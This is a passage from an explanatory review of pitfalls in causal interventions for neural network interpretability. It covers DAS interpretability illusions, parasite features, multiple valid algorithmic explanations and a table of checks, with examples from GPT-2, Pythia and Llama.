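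They used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in that MLP's hidden activations and one in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Normally the model prefers the right name by odds of about 33 to 1. The table shows how much of this preference, measured as a difference in logits, each swap removed on average. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the intended effect of the swap.

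| What the swap replaces | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| All activations at this place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a disconnected part of the direction, meaning a part that cannot influence the output by itself. Swapping the entire MLP activation even slightly raises the model's confidence in the right name. In the residual stream, every direction can affect some later layer, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if three important name-copying heads do not read from it. All the swaps there have similar effects except the one along the disconnected part.

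The MLP result held on test sentences with new names, objects and templates, so overfitting doesn't explain it. The effect was even stronger for a direction found after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is good evidence that the swap creates a pathway the trained network doesn't use.

Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the same pattern for facts in GPT2-XL. Swapping one direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. This may also explain why ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a simple change to one MLP's weights, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. They show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to intervening on one direction, and that this intervention has almost no effect without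 the disconnected part.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Inputs usually make activations vary partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can have a disconnected part. They regard this as a fact about the geometry of activations and see no error in using such a direction.

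To show that the test can reject a good direction, they apply it to *h*₃ in the toy network. This direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and a remainder of (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would count *h*₃ as illusory.

This calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length makes the output 5 again. The reply states in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but it removes the problem. However, the rescaled test also gives 5 for the illusory mixture of *h*₁ and *h*₂. The toy network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part from any direction that affects that output leaves the same line. The test therefore cannot distinguish a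 good direction from an illusory one in this network, with or without rescaling. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the test has much more to compare there.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the toy network can be read as computing *x* − *x* + *x*. If *a* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2 and *b* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/√2, the output is √2*a* − √2*b* + *h*₃, and in a normal run these terms are *x*, −*x* and *x*. The supposedly illusory swap replaces the first *x*, and on this reading *a* is as real a copy of the input as *h*₃.

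Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network. But in GPT-2, this reading would mean that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains a pair of signals that exactly cancel. They find that implausible, and the result with random weights supports their view.

The reply's criticism of the experiments is more convincing. Swapping the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a null result. They note that the measure in the table can reach 50% when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 50% reduction from a single component still matters, because three such components together would change the answer.

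In the experiments on facts, DAS was trained and tested on the same single pair of inputs. A direction that only reproduces the source input's answer would pass this test. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

When they repeated the search for the order of names, interchange intervention accuracy was 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Relying on this measure would have led to the right conclusion in this case. The disagreement matters more when a misleading direction scores well.

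### Activations the network never produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), by Grant and colleagues, treats the illusion as one example of a wider problem. Common interventions often move activations away from the values they take in normal runs. This is harmless if the activations move only in directions that don't affect the behaviour under study, but harmful if the change activates a hidden pathway, because the output then reflects a computation that normal inputs never trigger.

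The toy network shows both kinds. Its normal activations always have the form (*x*, 0, *x*). Swapping *h*₃ gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, but this differs from the normal activations for 5 only in *h*₁, which has no effect on the output. The illusory swap gives (3, 2, 1), which makes *h*₂ nonzero, although the output, 5, stays in the normal range.

Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. In normal runs, the output of the layer 8 MLP depends only weakly on the order of the names, at least along the direction that most affects the name-copying heads. Makelov and colleagues found a strong dependence in the opposite direction after the swap.

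Grant and colleagues propose adding a term to the training objective that penalizes altered activations for their distance from natural ones. For each swap, the natural activations come from real inputs that have the intended combination of variable values. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the diagonal swap moves an A input to (0, 1), whereas a real B input is at (1, 0), so the penalty would discourage the diagonal. The penalty makes harmful divergence less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it works only if real inputs with the intended combination exist. It may also penalize harmless differences.

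### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that a swap can be misleading even when both directions are active in normal runs and the network reads both, as long as it doesn't use the first to set the second.

In one thought experiment, a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and an added neuron records whether the subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Intervening along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction for number can nevertheless change the verb after "the woman next to the counter" from "is" to "are". Someone using DAS would conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb's number.

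The theorem behind this has three conditions:

- Some direction separates the inputs into two classes, with one class above a threshold and the other below its negative.
- Some direction steers the output, giving one kind of answer above a threshold and the other kind below its negative.
- The two directions are not parallel, and the two classes are far enough apart compared with the variation inside each class.

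The last condition requires

gap / spread > (max + *s*) / (2*d*)

where *d* and *s* are the thresholds for separating and steering. The spread is the largest difference within a class along the separating direction. The gap is the smallest distance between normal activations and a steering threshold, and max is the largest normal value, ignoring signs, along the steering direction.

For example, suppose sentences about men have values from −1.15 to −1.05 along the separating direction, and sentences about women have values from 1.05 to 1.15. Along the steering direction, all the sentences have values between −3 and −2.5, and the model chooses a plural verb when this value is above 2 and a singular verb when it is below −2. With *d* = 1 and *s* = 2, the left side of the condition is 0.5/0.1 = 5 and the right side is 5/2 = 2.5.

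Suppose the swap multiplies the difference in gender by 3 and adds the result to the steering value. Copying gender from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then adds at least 6.3, which raises even a value of −3 well above 2 and makes the verb plural. Copying it between two sentences about women changes the value by at most 0.3, which isn't enough to cross a threshold.

The three conditions guarantee a perfect match with an algorithm only if the network also solves the task in normal runs, as in the triviality theorem. The proof takes this for granted. The rule "women take plural verbs" fails this requirement because the model normally gives a singular verb.

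An invertible linear map can read along one direction and write along another, with any multiplier, whereas a rotation must read and write along the same direction and so cannot amplify the signal. Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations, which requires the classes to be much further apart. Its condition is *d* > max + *s*. In the example, *d* is 1 and would have to exceed 5.

### Gender and verbs, carries and sums

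Sutter and colleagues tested this with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activations and then applies a linear map to the first two coordinates. Each swap replaces one of these coordinates.

In Pythia-1b, such swaps made the subject's gender control the verb's number. Plain rotations also had some effect, but a weaker one. In Qwen2-1.5B, swaps at the best layer shifted the odds between singular and plural by a factor of about 17, compared with 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, a rotation did at least as well, with a factor of about 13, so restricting the map to rotations doesn't always prevent the problem.

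No researcher would propose that a competent English model chooses verbs this way. The second task, two-digit addition with a carry, is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. For example, adding 27 and 64 to get 91 requires a carry, but adding 18 and 11 doesn't. Copying the carry value of 0 from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81.

DAS with rotations had failed to locate the carry reliably in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. This could mean that the network represents the carry in a less simple form. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9, and each worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition would turn 91 into 88 just because the other sum in the swap has no carry. The map would apparently have found a "carry" that changes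 the answer by 10 whether or not the network uses one.

They also plotted how the output depends on position in the two-dimensional plane the map had found. For each point, they moved a random test prompt's activations there and recorded the change in the answer. Sums with and without a carry formed separate clusters, but both clusters lay in a region where the answer didn't change. Moving a sum from the no-carry cluster to the carry cluster therefore had no effect.

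The answer changed by 10 only on either side of the line joining the clusters. If the clusters are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), replacing a sum's first coordinate with the other cluster's moves it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), where the answer changes. This is the earlier two-coordinate example rotated by 45 degrees. The plot for gender and verbs had the same pattern, but for ordinary singular or plural subject-verb agreement, each cluster lay inside the region that produces its own kind of verb.

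Finally, they removed the plane from Llama's activations while the model did addition. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. Llama can therefore add almost as well without this plane. But as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, networks can compensate for missing components, so the intact model may still use it. The result also doesn't show whether Llama represents a carry elsewhere or in a non-linear form.

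Another of their examples involves reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". They trained a swap that used the subject's category, entertainment or food, to control whether Llama judged the review positive or negative. The swap changed the odds by a factor of about 37. Swaps between subjects of the same category also had an effect, but a much smaller one.

The weakest point in the account is the definition of "causally unrelated". Sutter and colleagues don't define the term exactly, but they propose two signs of it: the features are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't affect the threshold on the other. The term is easy to apply to gender and verb number, but harder to apply to a carry and the tens digit, which are related in correct addition.

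### Several algorithms for one network

Even without any spurious connection, a network can match more than one algorithm, and the same algorithm can match it in several places. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to list all the candidate explanations. The networks computed Boolean functions, which take and return only true or false. They also found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single part could have several interpretations.

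They suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is only to predict and control a network. That is reasonable when the explanations agree about every intervention of interest. Sutter and colleagues add that uniqueness wouldn't be sufficient, because the only alignment that fits might still be parasitic.

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) measured how much such explanations can disagree. Their images contain three handwritten digits in red or green ink. The first digit is a pointer. If it is below 5, it selects the second digit, and otherwise the third. The right answer is whether the selected digit is at least 5.

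In the images available to the auditor, digits of 5 or more were always red and smaller ones always green, so a network that reads colours gives the same answers on them as one that reads shapes. Recolouring a digit can make their answers differ. If the pointer is a 7 and the third digit is a red 9, both networks answer yes, but if someone recolours the 9 green, the network that reads colours answers no.

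The audit covered 50 networks, in which a single binary unit summarizes each digit. The intended model reads only shapes. The table shows how often this model mispredicted the effect of making up to two changes to an image. Each change recolours a digit or replaces it with one of the other size.

| Networks | Accuracy on ordinary images | Interventions mispredicted |
|---|---|---|
| Ink always matched size in training (5) | 100.0% | 52% |
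| Ink matched 99% of the time (5) | 99.7% | 6% |
| Ink matched 90% or 50% of the time (10) | 98.6% | 1% |
| Trained to use randomly chosen rules (20) | 99.0% | 33% |
| Output bypasses the pointer's unit (10) | 100.0% | 52% |

The intended model described the perfectly accurate networks worst. Adding ordinary images wouldn't help, since they never show a large green digit or a small red one. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that any method using only such images must mispredict at least 36% of these interventions for some network that fits the data.

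Well-chosen interventions solve the problem quickly. Each unit might respond when shape indicates a large digit, when colour does, only when both do, or when either does. With three digits, this gives 4³ = 64 candidate models. The method repeatedly chooses the easiest intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, then discards those that predict the wrong result. It stops when the remaining candidates agree on every allowed intervention. For image edits with up to two changes, it needed at most six interventions. Whenever the true model was among the candidates, the final predictions were correct for every allowed intervention.

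### When all the candidates are wrong

In the networks in the last row of the table, the pointer unit correctly encodes the pointer's size, but the output does not depend on this unit. It depends on the pointer's colour, through a separate path. None of the 64 candidates describes such a network, which is a weakness of this method.

For image edits, the method still predicted the behaviour correctly, because a model in which the pointer's unit reads colour gives the same answers. When the auditor could also change the units, every final model mispredicted at least one intervention with up to two changes. All the candidates predicted that flipping the pointer's unit would change which digit the network selects. The method only runs interventions for which the candidates' predictions differ, so it never tested this one.

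Khanzadeh and colleagues then tested each of these wrong models with up to 20 random interventions and exposed 93% of them. In a second study, where ink colour varied continuously, the figure was 69%. If a model is wrong about a share ρ of interventions, ln(20)/ρ random trials are enough to find an error with 95% probability. That is about 30 trials if the model is wrong about 10% of interventions and 300 if it is wrong about 1%.

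These networks were unusually easy to check because the researchers knew which unit corresponded to each digit. In an ordinary network, they would first have to learn an alignment, and that alignment could be illusory or parasitic.

### Which checks detect which errors

Together, these studies suggest the following checks:

| Check | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Swap all the activations at the same place, or the whole plane | Effects that appear only when a swap separates values that normally change together | Two real mechanisms may cancel |
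| Remove the disconnected part of a direction, then rescale the rest | Dependence on activations that nothing reads | Misses parasite features whose directions both have real uses |
| Compare altered activations with normal ones | States the network never reaches | Also flags harmless differences, and a parasite feature may pass |
| Plot the output across the plane | Classes of input that don't lie in the regions for their own outputs | Practical only for one or two dimensions |
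| Train the same kind of map for an absurd algorithm | A map flexible enough to connect unrelated things | The original algorithm may still be right |
| Remove the directions and repeat the task | Directions the task doesn't need | Later layers may compensate |
| Run interventions on which rival algorithms disagree | Wrong algorithms among the candidates | Misses errors that all the candidates share |
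| Use new inputs and random interventions | Overfitting and shared errors | Rare errors need many trials |

The first check is a good place to start because it needs little compute and no further training. In GPT-2, swapping the whole MLP activation would have immediately cast doubt on the learned direction. For the carry in Llama, copying both coordinates of the plane instead of one would have left the answer unchanged.
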